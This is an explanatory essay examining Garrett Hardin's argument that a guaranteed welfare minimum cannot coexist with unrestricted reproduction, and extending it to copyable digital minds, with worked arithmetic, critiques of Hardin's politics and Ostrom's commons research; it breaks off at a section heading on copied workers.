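# Guaranteed Welfare Minimums and Unrestricted Reproduction: Hardin's Argument and Minds That Can Be Copied

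## The claim and the terms it depends on

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that a society cannot for long both guarantee everyone born a share of common resources and leave reproduction to individual choice. If it tries, its population grows until the resources no longer cover the guarantee. Whether a society can do both is an old question in political economy and population ethics, and Hardin's essay gives the best-known negative answer.

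Hardin wrote about human families. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman apply his reasoning to minds that run on computers. Such minds could multiply far faster than people, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a universal safety net would then need rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

The claim depends largely on what "guarantee" and "leaving reproduction to choice" mean. People use "guarantee" for at least three arrangements, and population growth affects each one differently.

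### Three kinds of guarantee

A guaranteed minimum, or floor, is an income or set of goods that a society assures to every member, regardless of earnings. In its strict form, it is a fixed amount per person, so each new member adds the same amount to the total cost. A society can also divide a fixed fund equally among whoever is alive, without promising anyone a particular amount, or help only the people who cannot support themselves.

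Suppose a society has a fund of 1,000 units a year and sets the floor at 10 units per person, enough for 100 people. The population starts at 50 and doubles each generation. After one generation, there are 100 people and the floor uses the whole fund. After two, there are 200 people and the floor would require 2,000 units, but the fund can provide only 5 per person.

| Generations passed | People | Cost of a floor of 10 each | Equal share of the fund | Cost of 10 each for those in need, if they are one in five |
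|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 5 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 800 |
| 4 | 800 | 8,000 | 1.25 | 1,600 |

The promise of 10 a head fails in the second generation, even if nobody is idle or dishonest, because the fund divided by the head count is then less than 10.

A promise of equal shares cannot fail in this way. A society that promises each member an equal part of whatever the fund contains can keep that promise with 200 members or 200,000, even if each share shrinks below what a person needs to stay alive.

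The cost of helping those in need depends on how many people cannot support themselves, which may or may not rise with the population. If ten of the original 50 need help and all the later arrivals earn their own living, the bill stays at 100 units however many are born. If one person in five always needs help, the bill passes 1,000 in the fourth generation. Population growth can therefore exhaust this kind of guarantee too, but only if it increases the number of people in need. If every newcomer is in need, each one costs as much as under a floor per head.

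*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) draws a related distinction between an equal stipend and one that a society rations by benefit, so that the money goes wherever it buys the most life. The second kind would favour whoever is cheapest to keep alive, whether or not they are in need.

The example holds the fund fixed, and real societies do not have fixed funds. New people grow up, work and pay taxes. Suppose each person adds 6 units a year on average. The fund is then 1,000 + 6*N* for a population of *N*, the floor costs 10*N*, and the two are equal at *N* = 250. More generally, if *F* is the part of the fund that does not depend on population, *f* the floor and *t* the average contribution per head, the society can keep its promise to

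*N* = *F* / (*f* − *t*)

people, provided that *t* is smaller than *f*. Once *t* equals *f* the limit disappears, because the members between them pay for their own floor. Hardin's arithmetic has nothing to work on in a society of that sort. It may come back into play if *t* falls as the population rises, and there is a reason to expect a fall wherever land or energy is in fixed supply: each additional worker then has less to work with and tends to add less than the one before.

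A larger fund adds less time than one might expect. If the fund in the original example were a thousand times as large, it would have room for 100,000 people, and about ten more doublings would fill it. At one doubling per thirty-year generation, that would take about three centuries. The length of "for long" therefore depends far more on how quickly a population doubles than on how rich the society was at the start.

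### Freedom to reproduce

Freedom to reproduce is the right to decide alone how many children to have or copies to make. Two rights are easily confused here. One is a right to non-interference, under which no official may forbid a birth, fine the parents for it or make them apply for a permit. The other is a claim on other people's resources, under which a person who has a child may require the rest of society to help support it.

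A society can grant non-interference without granting a claim to support. Its members may then have as many children as they wish but must feed them themselves. No fund runs out under this rule, although children may go hungry. A society could also grant support without non-interference, by paying for every child but limiting how many each person may have.

The difficulty comes from a third possibility, which is roughly the position of a modern state that guarantees a minimum to every member, including those who arrived last week. Such a state may recognise no claim by parents, but it does not limit how many children they have. The claim belongs to the child, yet everybody else owes as much as if it belonged to the parents, since each decision to have a child commits them to another 10 units a year. A state can therefore reject the idea that parents are entitled to public support for any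 number of children and still end up providing it, because it refuses to let a child suffer for its parents' choice.

Freedom to reproduce does not by itself produce population growth. If fifty people are free to have ten children each but have only enough children to replace themselves, their population will never reach the limit of what the fund can support. Hardin's claim also needs a premise about how many children free people will actually have over many generations.

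### Subsistence, the Malthusian outcome and external cost

Subsistence is the income just sufficient to keep a mind or body going. A floor can be well above subsistence, and in rich countries it probably would be. If subsistence in the example is 4 units, the fund can keep 250 people alive, so no one starves in the second generation even though the society breaks its promise of 10 units each. In the third generation an equal share is 2.5 units, and people with no other income die. A society may therefore fail to pay the floor long before incomes fall to subsistence.

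A Malthusian outcome, named after Thomas Robert Malthus, is a state in which population has grown until the typical member lives at subsistence. The definition concerns only income, so it leaves open whether such a life is bad. Bostrom imagines humans in this state after the arrival of advanced machine intelligence, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*. Most of them might be idle and very poor, living on savings or state subsidies, yet have access to virtual reality and to medicine that prevents ageing.

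An external cost is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. The equal-share version of the example gives a clean case. With 100 people in the society, each receives 10 units. One of them has a child, and each share falls to about 9.9. The parent loses about a tenth of a unit. The other 99 people lose about 9.8 units between them, and none of them had any part in the decision. A parent who weighs only the effect on his or her own share will hardly notice it. (The parent also bears private costs such as time and worry, and for human beings these are large.)

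Economists use the same idea to explain why people overuse open-access resources, which anyone may use without limit, such as a high-seas fishery with no quotas. A managed commons is also shared, but its users have rules on who may belong and how much each may take.

### Digital minds, emulations and copies

A digital mind is a mind running on a computer. One kind is an emulation, also called an upload or em, which engineers would make by modelling a particular human brain in software. No one has yet emulated a human being. A copy is a new running instance of an existing digital mind, and it has its own experiences from the moment it starts. The creator of a mind is the person, firm, state or digital mind that causes it to exist. Bostrom and Shulman use "creator" in much the same way, for both the developer of an AI system and whoever later starts a particular instance of it.

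The argument about copies assumes that digital minds have moral status. Bostrom and Shulman adopt a definition on which an entity has moral status if it or its interests matter to some degree for its own sake. They think that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and they find it unclear whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree. Other philosophers deny that a computer could be conscious at all. If they are right, the copies are only running programs, and nobody owes them a guaranteed welfare minimum. Anyone who rejects the assumption can therefore set aside the digital half of the problem while keeping the human half.

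Even if digital minds count, someone has to decide how to count them. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person who was copied. The cost of guaranteeing each person a welfare floor depends heavily on the answer. A thousand copies of one mind would share a single floor if they are one person, but would raise the cost a thousandfold if each is a person. In a later paper, Bostrom and Shulman allow that closely related instances might hold some rights collectively, but also maintain that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. The second point seems more important for a welfare guarantee, because each copy needs its own computing power to keep running and has something to lose if that power stops. The argument therefore treats every copy as a separate claimant.

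A digital mind may also need far less than a human to subsist. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year. On those figures, a digital mind needs 1/120 as much energy as a human, so a fund that can keep 250 humans at subsistence could keep 30,000 such minds. If the fund were divided equally, a share too small to keep any human alive might still leave the digital members of the society comfortably off.

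### Malthus and Lloyd

Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. His principle is that unchecked population grows by multiplication, while the food supply grows at best by addition. He illustrated this with the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 for population and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for food. Since population cannot exceed the food supply for long, either fewer births or more deaths must hold it down. A better harvest or a new field therefore improves life only for a while, because families grow in response until food per head falls back to where it was. One of his conclusions was that England should phase out its relief for the poor.

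William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, added an explanation of why sensible people would not stop in time. In his *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (1833), he compared a man who puts more cattle into his own field with one who puts them on a common. In the private field, whatever the new animals eat is lost to the owner's existing cattle, so he has every reason to stop when the grass runs short. On the common, the loss is spread over everybody's cattle, and he bears only a small part of it. This is the same kind of external cost as in the 100-person example, with pasture in place of units. EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd* traces the idea from these lectures through the economist H. Scott Gordon to Hardin, and reports Hardin's later remark that he should have called his essay "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons".

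### Three responses

A society that accepts the claim can respond in three ways. It can restrict reproduction to keep membership within what the fund can support. It can limit the guarantee, for instance by lowering the floor or making creators pay for the minds they create. Or it can let the population grow without restriction and accept that most minds will eventually live at subsistence.

Few people welcome that last prospect, but some object to the usual reasons for resisting it. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson criticises people who want strong limits on all reproduction and see little value in "Malthusian minds". He points out that nearly every human and animal mind was Malthusian until a few centuries ago.

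The three-way choice is a reconstruction that Hardin did not himself present in 1968. He argued for restricting reproduction through coercion that the members of society would agree to.

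## Hardin's argument of 1968, premise by premise

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) reworks a presidential address that Hardin, a biology professor at Santa Barbara, gave that June in Utah to the Pacific Division of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The economist William Fischel notes that Hardin's primary target was population growth, though most readers know the paper for its story about cattle on a shared pasture.

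### No technical solution

Hardin begins with nuclear weapons. Two scientists, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, had concluded that the arms race was giving both sides more military power but less security, and that this dilemma had no technical solution. Hardin borrows the phrase and defines a technical solution as one that requires new techniques from the natural sciences but little or no change in what people value or think right. As an example of a problem without one, he gives winning at tick-tack-toe against an opponent who understands the game perfectly. No one can do this within the rules, and hitting the opponent over the head would mean abandoning the game.

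He puts population in the same class. Some people hope that better wheat or farming the seas will let them escape overpopulation without giving up anything they now enjoy. Hardin replies that a finite world can support only a finite population, so growth must eventually stop, and better farming only changes the number at which it does. He admits that he cannot prove the world is finite, but he thinks that acting as though it were infinite would greatly increase human misery over the next few generations. He thinks even unlimited energy would not help, because a growing population would then have to get rid of the heat.

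Hardin argues that the best population is smaller than the largest one the world could feed, though he does not say by how much. On his figures, a person needs about 1,600 kilocalories a day to stay alive, and everything else people do, from work to playing music, takes more energy. A society that spent all its energy on supporting as many people as possible would have none left for anything but survival.

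All this shows only that growth has to stop at some point. It could stop without coercion because people came to want small families. That would be a change in values, so it would not count as a technical solution, and this part of the paper does not rule it out.

### The herdsman's calculation

Hardin uses Lloyd's pasture story to explain why people go past a limit they can see. Any herdsman may graze as many animals as he likes. For centuries this does no harm, because war, poaching and disease keep both people and cattle below the number the land can carry. When conditions improve, each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds when he sells it, so Hardin puts the gain at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, then another, and the other herdsmen do the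 same.

Taken literally, these figures mean that the group breaks even, since it gains 1 and loses 1. For the story to be a tragedy, the extra animal must do more damage than it is worth. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra animal is worth 100 to its owner but reduces the value of the shared grazing by 150. The owner bears a tenth of that loss, or 15, and so gains 85. The other nine lose 135 between them, so the group is 50 worse off.

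If all ten add an animal, each gains 100 and bears a tenth of the 1,500 total loss, which is 150. Each ends up 50 worse off than if none had added one. One herdsman's results, depending on what the others do, are as follows.

| | The other nine add nothing | The other nine add one animal each |
|---|---|---|
| He adds an animal | Gains 85 | Loses 50 |
| He adds nothing | No change | Loses 135 |

The herdsman is better off by 85 in either column if he adds the animal. He need not be greedy or short-sighted to add it, because even if he foresees exactly where this leads, holding back makes him poorer without saving the pasture.

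More generally, let *b* be what an extra animal is worth to its owner, *c* its total cost to the group and *n* the number of herdsmen. The owner gains if *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, and the group loses if *c* is greater than *b*. Both are true whenever

*b* < *c* < *nb*.

If *b* is 100 and there are ten herdsmen, that range includes every cost between 100 and 1,000. With a hundred herdsmen, it extends to 10,000. With only one, no cost falls within the range, which is Lloyd's point about the private field.

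The calculation assumes that the herdsmen cannot make and enforce a rule among themselves. Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying communities that did so. Hardin later regretted leaving out the word "unmanaged", and he told Straub (1997), in *Living in a World of Limits*, that he should also have specified a "crowded world".

### "Freedom To Breed Is Intolerable"

Under this heading Hardin moves from grazing cattle to having children. He first imagines a world where every family lives on its own resources. Parents who had more children than they could look after would see some of them die, and would leave fewer descendants than more careful parents. The ornithologist David Lack had found that this kind of feedback limits the number of offspring birds produce. Hardin writes that if human families lived this way, the public would have no interest in controlling how many children anyone had.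 He does not propose a return to such a world, and he doubts that it ever existed.

The welfare state removes the feedback, because once a society has committed to feeding every child, parents with more children than they can support no longer lose the extra ones, and other people pay part of the cost. The parent is then in the same position as the herdsman, except that the shared resource is public funds instead of grass. Hardin concludes that to combine freedom to breed with an equal right to the commons for everyone born is "to lock the world into a tragic course of action".

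Hardin does not say whether the equal right is to an equal share or to a fixed amount, so the tragedy could be either that each person's share shrinks or that not everyone can be given the fixed amount.

His claim about self-supporting families is also too strong. The economist Bryan Caplan has defended something close to it, arguing that any harm population growth does to living standards stays within the family as long as parents pay for their own children. Collins (2011), in *Population and the tragedy of the commons*, lists costs that reach other people even when parents pay for everything. More people compete for a fixed amount of beachfront land, and wages rose after the Black Death reduced the number of workers. Hardin himself had argued a few pages earlier that population growth causes pollution, which harms strangers whether or not there is a welfare state. Abolishing public support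 would therefore reduce the external cost of a birth but not eliminate it.

### The 1967 statement on family size

Hardin accuses the United Nations of pursuing this tragic course. He reports that in late 1967 some thirty nations agreed that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights describes the family as the fundamental unit of society. From this they inferred that any decision about the family's size "must irrevocably rest with the family itself". Hardin calls it painful to deny this right and compares himself to a resident of seventeenth-century Salem who denied that there were witches. He denies it anyway and says that people who love the truth must deny the validity of the Universal Declaration.

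That goes further than his argument requires. The historian Roman Birke, in *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)*, shows that Article 16 of the Declaration, which protects the right to marry and found a family, does not mention family size, and that the drafters of 1947 and 1948 never discussed population growth. One can therefore accept every article and still reject the inference. Article 25 does contain something like a guaranteed minimum, since it gives everyone a right to an adequate standard of living. Hardin had to reject only the combination of that guarantee with an unlimited right to have children.

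The statement was also meant to promote population control, which Hardin does not mention. Birke traces it to John D. Rockefeller III, the founder of the Population Council, who recruited thirty heads of state to sign a declaration in favour of population control. He and U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, agreed to make human rights its main selling point. The *Statement on Population by World Leaders* warns that unplanned population growth threatens the world, and calls the opportunity to decide the number and spacing of one's children "a basic human right". The sentence that Hardin quotes is stronger, and his endnote credits it to U Thant. In May 1968, six weeks before Hardin's address, a UN conference in Tehran affirmed a similar right by 49 votes to none, with seven abstentions. According to UNFPA, the UN's population agency, the conference's proclamation was the first global agreement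 to do so.

The signatories shared Hardin's worry about population numbers, but they believed that most parents wanted to plan their families and lacked the means, so more freedom would bring fewer births. Hardin thought that parents who were free to choose would go on having too many children. The herdsman's calculation cannot settle this disagreement about how people behave.

### Five premises

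Hardin does not list his premises. Put in order, they come to five.

1. Resources are finite.
2. Everyone born has a claim on them.
3. Parents decide alone how many children to have, and bear only part of the cost.
4. Some people will have more children than they can support once public support removes the check on them.
5. Appeals to conscience fail, because people who restrain themselves leave fewer descendants.

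The first premise is a claim about the physical world. The second describes a rule that a society may adopt or repeal. The third describes another rule, that parents alone decide how many children to have, and adds a claim about who pays for them. Who pays varies by country, since parents everywhere bear some of the cost of a child and in some places nearly all of it.

Two of the steps between these premises are purely logical, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusions. First, if resources are finite, everyone has a claim to a fixed amount, and the population keeps growing faster than the resources do, the claims will eventually exceed the resources. Second, if a parent bears only part of the burden of a birth, some births that are worthwhile for the parent will be a loss for the group. Hardin relies on premises 4 and 5 to show that the population will in fact keep growing,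 which neither step establishes. Those premises are largely claims about people, and he offers little evidence for them.

Premise 4 says only that *some* people will have too many children. If others have few, the total may still fall. Premise 5, which Hardin takes from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, is supposed to close this gap. If a government asks everyone to have small families, some people will comply more readily than others. Those who ignore the request will produce a larger part of the next generation, and their children will tend to resemble them. After enough generations, the request will affect few people. Hardin adds that the resemblance need not be genetic, since children can also learn from their parents to want large families.

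In a hypothetical society of 1,000 people, for example, 990 belong to families that have slightly too few children to replace themselves, so their number falls by a tenth each generation. The other ten belong to families that double each generation. At first the majority's decline hides the minority's growth, and the total falls to about 800 by the third generation. By the sixth it is back above 1,000, and by the tenth over 10,000, nearly all of them descended from the original ten.

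The result in this example depends on children choosing the same family size as their parents. If half of the children in the large families grow up to want small ones, the ten are replaced by ten in each generation, and the group never grows. In general, a group whose numbers would multiply by *g* each generation, but which keeps only a fraction *r* of its children, grows only if *gr* is greater than 1. The logic of premise 5 is sound, but its consequences depend on *r*, which we can learn only by studying actual families.

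The process may also be very slow. In the passage Hardin quotes, Darwin thought it might take hundreds of generations, which for humans means thousands of years. Hardin still wanted people to give up the freedom to breed "very soon". Selection against conscience cannot explain that urgency. Only premise 4 can, if enough people alive today would have more children than they can support.

Hardin's second objection to appeals to conscience does not depend on heredity. When people ask someone to hold back for the common good, they tell him openly that they will condemn him as irresponsible if he refuses. But he also privately suspects that they will think him a simpleton if he complies, since everyone else will go on using the commons. The herdsman in the table who adds nothing and loses 135 fairly fits that description. Hardin thinks that receiving both messages harms people psychologically.

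### Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon

If conscience cannot limit births, Hardin sees no alternative to coercion. He uses the word for more than force. Society forbids bank robbery outright, but it controls parking with meters and fines, which let drivers stay as long as they are willing to pay. He recommends only "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He says people need not enjoy the arrangement. They don't enjoy taxes either, but they accept them because they know that voluntary payment would favour those without a conscience.

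This works well for the herdsmen. A fee of 90 for each extra animal would more than cancel the gain of 85, and all ten would have reason to vote for it, since each of them loses 50 without it. The coercion is fully mutual because it makes everyone it binds better off.

Births are different if premise 4 is true. The premise divides people into some who would have too many children and others who would not. A limit would barely restrict the second group, and they could impose it on the first by majority vote. Hardin's phrase requires only a majority to agree, so it permits coercion that falls mainly on people who did not agree to it. This unfairness does not much trouble him. He regards private property with inheritance as unjust too, but defends it because "Injustice is preferable to total ruin."

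Hardin says almost nothing in the paper about how coercion would limit births. He proposes no maximum number of children, no penalty for exceeding it, and no authority to decide such things. Collins notices the same gap. Hardin gives taxes and parking meters as examples of coercion in general, but does not say whether he would tax births, ration them or physically prevent them. He was more specific elsewhere. *Garrett Hardin*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights organisation, reports that he praised China's one-child policy and suggested that forcible sterilisation was a viable option. In his interview with Straub, he preferred rewards, provided that people received them only after having fewer children.

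### Hardin's politics

Readers have been particularly suspicious of the sentence in which Hardin asks how a welfare state should deal with a family, religion, race or class that adopts "overbreeding as a policy to secure its own aggrandizement". He gives no example of such a group and no evidence that one exists. His argument does not need the remark, since premise 4 requires only that some people have more children than they can support, for whatever reason. But a parent who miscalculates is a different problem from a group that seeks power through numbers, and much of Hardin's later writing was about such groups.

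In Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Commons* (2019), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger called Hardin a racist, a eugenicist and a nativist. The Southern Poverty Law Center supplies much of the detail. Hardin sat on the boards of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, an anti-immigration group, and of the white-nationalist Social Contract Press. He took grants from the Pioneer Fund, which promoted racist pseudo-science. He also wrote that a culture that outbreeds another on the same territory commits "passive genocide", and gave Muslims as his example.

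Most of this evidence comes from after 1968, and Hardin's views may have changed over thirty years. But *Debunking the 'Tragedy of the Commons'*, an article in the socialist journal *Links*, cites a 1966 biology textbook in which Hardin argued for "control of breeding" of people he considered genetically defective. So when he wrote the paper, he was already interested in who had children as well as how many they had.

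By 1997, at least, the number of people was not Hardin's main reason for wanting to keep immigrants out. In an interview, Straub asked him whether restricting immigration would let Americans have larger families without increasing the population. Hardin agreed that the arithmetic worked, then said that there were "more powerful" reasons for restriction and called a multiethnic society a disaster.

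Hardin's critics sometimes describe the 1968 paper as worse than it is. In a post for Scientific American, Mildenberger says Hardin dwelt at length on the benefits of letting the children of improvident parents starve, but the words come from a single conditional sentence about a world that Hardin doubted had ever existed. The Southern Poverty Law Center says he claimed that certain racial groups had adopted overbreeding as a policy, but he asked a question about any cohesive group and accused none. That reading does fit what he later wrote about Muslims.

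None of this shows that the argument is wrong, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who put them together. Mildenberger grants that the origin of Hardin's idea "should not automatically condemn its merits". A reply to him, Scientific American's *Climate Change Is a Fourfold Tragedy*, likewise accepts what he says about Hardin's politics and discusses the idea separately. Others had already reached much of the argument from a very different starting point. India's vice-president, Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan, said in 1952 that his country could not honour its commitment to human rights unless it limited its population, and in 1959 its deputy foreign minister, Lakshmi Menon, denied that parents had a right to leave "an indefinite number of children to the care of the State". Birke quotes both. They wanted to make the guarantee affordable for a poor, newly independent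 country.

Hardin's motives matter more for premise 4 than for premises 1, 2 and 3, because readers have to take his word for it. Anyone can check whether land is limited, what the law promises and who pays for a child, but Hardin presented no figures on how families respond to public support. He later dismissed as "absolutely wrong" the idea that poor people would have fewer children if they became richer. Because he already thought that the wrong people were having children, he would have found premise 4 easy to believe.

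Premise 5 is the most vulnerable because it is easy to replace the individuals in it with ethnic groups. John Tanton, who founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform, did this in 1986 when he asked, in a remark collected by the Southern Poverty Law Center (2008), whether "homo contraceptivus" could compete with "homo progenitiva" if the country did not control its borders. The names resemble those Charles Galton Darwin had given his two human types. Darwin's types were people, possibly within the same family, who differed in how much they wanted children, whereas Tanton's were natives and immigrants. Tanton's version also requires that immigrant families keep their higher birth rates from one generation to the next, and nothing in Hardin's 1968 paper supports that claim.

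## Whether a welfare system is a commons

Hardin compares public funds to a pasture and children to cattle. But historians and social scientists deny that shared pastures usually worked as he described. A child, unlike a cow, may also grow up to contribute more to public funds than they received.

### Open access and common property

The historical objection is that Hardin described open access and called it a commons. *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy* (Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, 1975) points out that in English common law, German land law and Roman law, common property belongs to a group of co-equal owners who may keep everyone else out. On this usage, a high-seas fishery is not common property, because it has no owners.

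European villagers limited grazing on their commons. The season opened and closed on the same dates for everyone, and owners could graze only as many animals as they had fodder to keep for the rest of the year. If that still allowed too many animals, each household received a quota, for example one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. The English called this stinting.

According to Buck's *No Tragedy on the Commons* (1985), only people who had inherited or received a right could use medieval English commons. She attributes the commons' decline to land reforms, the industrial revolution and widespread abuse of the rules. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop blame landlords who enclosed the land for sheep or more intensive farming, and they deny that overgrazing was a cause. The two accounts do not quite agree, because abuse of grazing rules is roughly the overgrazing Hardin feared. In *Avoiding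 Tragedies*, De Moor uses the account books of a Flemish common to argue that its members managed it sustainably in the eighteenth century.

By 1990 there were enough case studies for a general review. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later*, sorted them into open access, private property, communal property and state property. Hardin was largely right about open access, under which whalers depleted one stock after another and hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon. But communities that owned a resource together usually kept outsiders away from it. State ownership sometimes made matters worse. Nepal's government, alarmed by deforestation, nationalised the country's forests in 1957. Villagers who had lost control of nearby woods often began to cut whatever they could get, and deforestation sped up. In 1976 the government began experimenting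 with returning communal rights.

The review found successes and failures under private, communal and state property alike. It concludes that Hardin's tragedy follows only if access is open, nothing constrains individual behaviour, demand exceeds supply and the users cannot change the rules.

### Törbel

The most detailed reply to Hardin is Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which examines shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted between 100 and 1,000 years. One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its families owned their grain plots, gardens and hayfields privately, but in summer they grazed their cows on a mountain meadow that the village owned in common.

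In 1483 the residents of Törbel signed articles setting up an association to regulate the meadow, the forests and the wasteland. A foreigner who bought land in the village gained no right to any of these, and the existing members decided whether to admit him. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the meadow than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined people who exceeded this limit and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to check. Cheating was also hard to hide, because the cows were counted on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese. Owners contributed labour or fees for upkeep, usually in proportion to their cattle.

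Netting reported that the 1517 rule was still in force when he studied the village, and the land had stayed productive for centuries. Ostrom calls such arrangements successful but strongly doubts that they were the best possible. She also gives cases where users failed to agree and the resource deteriorated or people fought each other.

Törbel did admit people by birth. All legitimate children inherited equal shares of their parents' private land and, with it, access to the common meadow. The winter rule kept this from increasing the number of cows. If a family grew enough hay for twelve cows and left its fields to four children, each child could winter three, and the meadow would still receive twelve. With eight children, each could winter half as many, and the total would be the same. A large family therefore made its own members poorer without reducing its neighbours' grazing.

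The villagers also had fewer children than they might have had. Until the population grew in the nineteenth century, late marriage, widespread celibacy, long gaps between births and emigration held down the use of the land. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop report similar limits in hunting and gathering societies, which had customs and taboos about marriage and breastfeeding, and whose groups split and moved to new territory when they became too large. These cases show that people can share a resource for centuries without ruining it, but they are weaker evidence that people can do so however many children they have.

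### Hardin's revision

Hardin later conceded much of this. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) called leaving out the word "unmanaged" the original essay's "weightiest mistake". He held that an unmanaged commons is certain to be ruined once overuse sets in, while a managed one may work or fail depending on the details. By a managed commons he meant either socialism or private enterprise. Törbel does not clearly fit either category, because the villagers neither divided the meadow among themselves nor handed it to a government. Hardin conceded nothing on population, and still thought that its growth lay behind every new restriction on freedom.

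If only unmanaged commons are doomed, Hardin's argument about births depends on whether a welfare system is managed.

### Membership by birth

Feeny and colleagues define a common-property resource as one that is hard to keep people out of and where each person's use leaves less for others. A welfare fund meets only the second condition. Officials decide who qualifies, set the amounts, check claims and prosecute fraud. Patrolling an ocean is expensive, but a benefits office can simply decline to pay. If it pays for a newborn child, it does so because the law requires it.

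Ostrom drew a set of design principles from commons that lasted, and two of them are relevant to welfare systems. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a lasting commons has clear boundaries, including a definition of which individuals or households are entitled to harvest. It also keeps what members receive in proportion to what they contribute in labour, materials or money.

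A state that guarantees a minimum to everyone born in it satisfies the boundary principle only with respect to outsiders. It can refuse foreigners, as Törbel did, but every birth adds a member, and the existing members have no say. Births added members in Törbel too, but the village could admit every child because it did not promise any of them grazing for a fixed number of cows. A child there inherited a right to graze as many cows as he could feed in winter, which might be none, whereas a guaranteed minimum entitles each child to 10 units a year, whatever the parents own and however many siblings there are.

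A floor also departs from the principle of proportion, and does so on purpose, since it exists partly for people who can contribute nothing.

Neither departure proves that a floor must fail. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, Ostrom reports Edella Schlager's comparison of inshore fisheries. Fishers who could regulate the catch but had no right to keep newcomers out still organised themselves, although those who could exclude people did better. A government that will not turn away newborns is in a rather similar position because it can still change taxes and benefits, though whether it needs to change them depends on what the newborns go on to do.

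### Cattle and children

A herdsman keeps the money from selling his extra cow, but parents do not own their child's future earnings. They pay for much of the child's upbringing, and once the child starts work, the child's taxes help fund strangers' pensions and hospitals. Hardin's third premise counts the costs that parents pass on to other people but omits these benefits.

Some of those benefits are large. Grown children nurse the old, including old people who had no children. If a country's population doubles and it keeps the same army, each taxpayer's share of the cost halves. A new idea can serve a hundred million people as easily as one million, so a larger population may have more ideas without each person getting less use from them. (More people also cause more pollution and crowding, which do not appear in the accounts of a welfare fund.)

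Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment doesn't reduce what is left for others. If children resemble public goods, the usual worry about the commons is reversed. Parents may have too few children from everyone else's point of view, because they weigh their own costs but ignore most of the benefits to strangers.

Some philosophers conclude that people without children owe parents a contribution. One objection is that nobody asked parents to benefit others by having children, and most had them for reasons of their own. In *Children as Public Goods?* (2013), the philosopher Serena Olsaretti answers that children are better described as socialised goods. Societies have set up tax and pension systems that collect part of what children later produce and share it out, so the childless do not benefit by accident. The argument concerns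 fairness between parents and non-parents, and it holds only where the children bring other people a net benefit.

### The net-contribution condition

Let *T*(*N*) be everything that a fund receives in a year when the society has *N* members, including any income from public land, and let *f* again be the floor. After paying everyone, the fund has a surplus of

*T*(*N*) − *fN*.

One more member changes that surplus by

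[*T*(*N* + 1) − *T*(*N*)] − *f*.

The surplus shrinks only if the part in square brackets is smaller than *f*, meaning the new member adds less than he or she draws. Even then, the promise can be kept until the surplus is gone.

What a newcomer adds can differ greatly from the average contribution. If a hundred people pay 12 units each and the floor is 10, the surplus is 200. If the next arrival has only poor land to farm and can pay 6, the surplus falls to 196. Fifty such arrivals would use it up, even though the original members still pay more than they draw. The bracket also includes any change in what other people pay. Someone who invents a better plough may add far more than their own taxes, and someone who undercuts other workers may add less.

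Timing complicates the condition for human beings, who cost a welfare fund money for about twenty years before they pay into it. In an invented example, a person draws 10 units a year until age 20, pays in 15 more than they draw each year from 20 to 65, and then draws 15 a year until death at 85. Over a lifetime this person costs the fund 500 and contributes 675, a gain of 175. But the fund has to pay its bills every year, and the population's mix of ages depends on how fast births are growing. The yearly balance in this example is as follows.

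| Yearly change in the number of births | Balance of the fund for each child born that year |
|---|---|
| Falls by 3% | −597 |
| No change | +175 |
| Rises by 3% | +23 |
| Rises by 5% | −34 |

When births rise by 5 per cent a year, the number of children doubles about every fourteen years. So many members are then too young to work that the fund runs a deficit, although each member would repay the fund over a lifetime. This comes close to Hardin's conclusion, though nobody is a net burden. Human populations rarely grow that fast through births alone. A steep fall in births does far more damage in this example, because few workers must then support many pensioners.

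The last three rows also show the present value of a birth to the fund if the growth rates are read as interest rates. That value falls from a gain of 23 at 3 per cent interest to a loss of 34 at 5 per cent, because the costs come early and most of the taxes come late.

Demographers have made calculations of this kind with real taxes and benefits. Ronald Lee and Timothy Miller compared the taxes that an American newborn could expect to pay with the public spending that he or she could expect to receive at each age, and found that the average birth left other taxpayers better off. *Fiscal Externalities of Becoming a Parent* (Wolf, Lee and colleagues, 2011) compared Americans who have children with those who do not, and also found that parenthood had a positive net effect on public budgets. These averages reflect one rich country's schools, taxes and pensions. They do not rule out a loss on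 some births, or on most births in a country that collects little tax or lives off a fixed stock of oil. But they are strong evidence against the assumption, in Hardin's comparison with cattle, that an additional child normally drains the fund.

### Copied workers and a glut of labour

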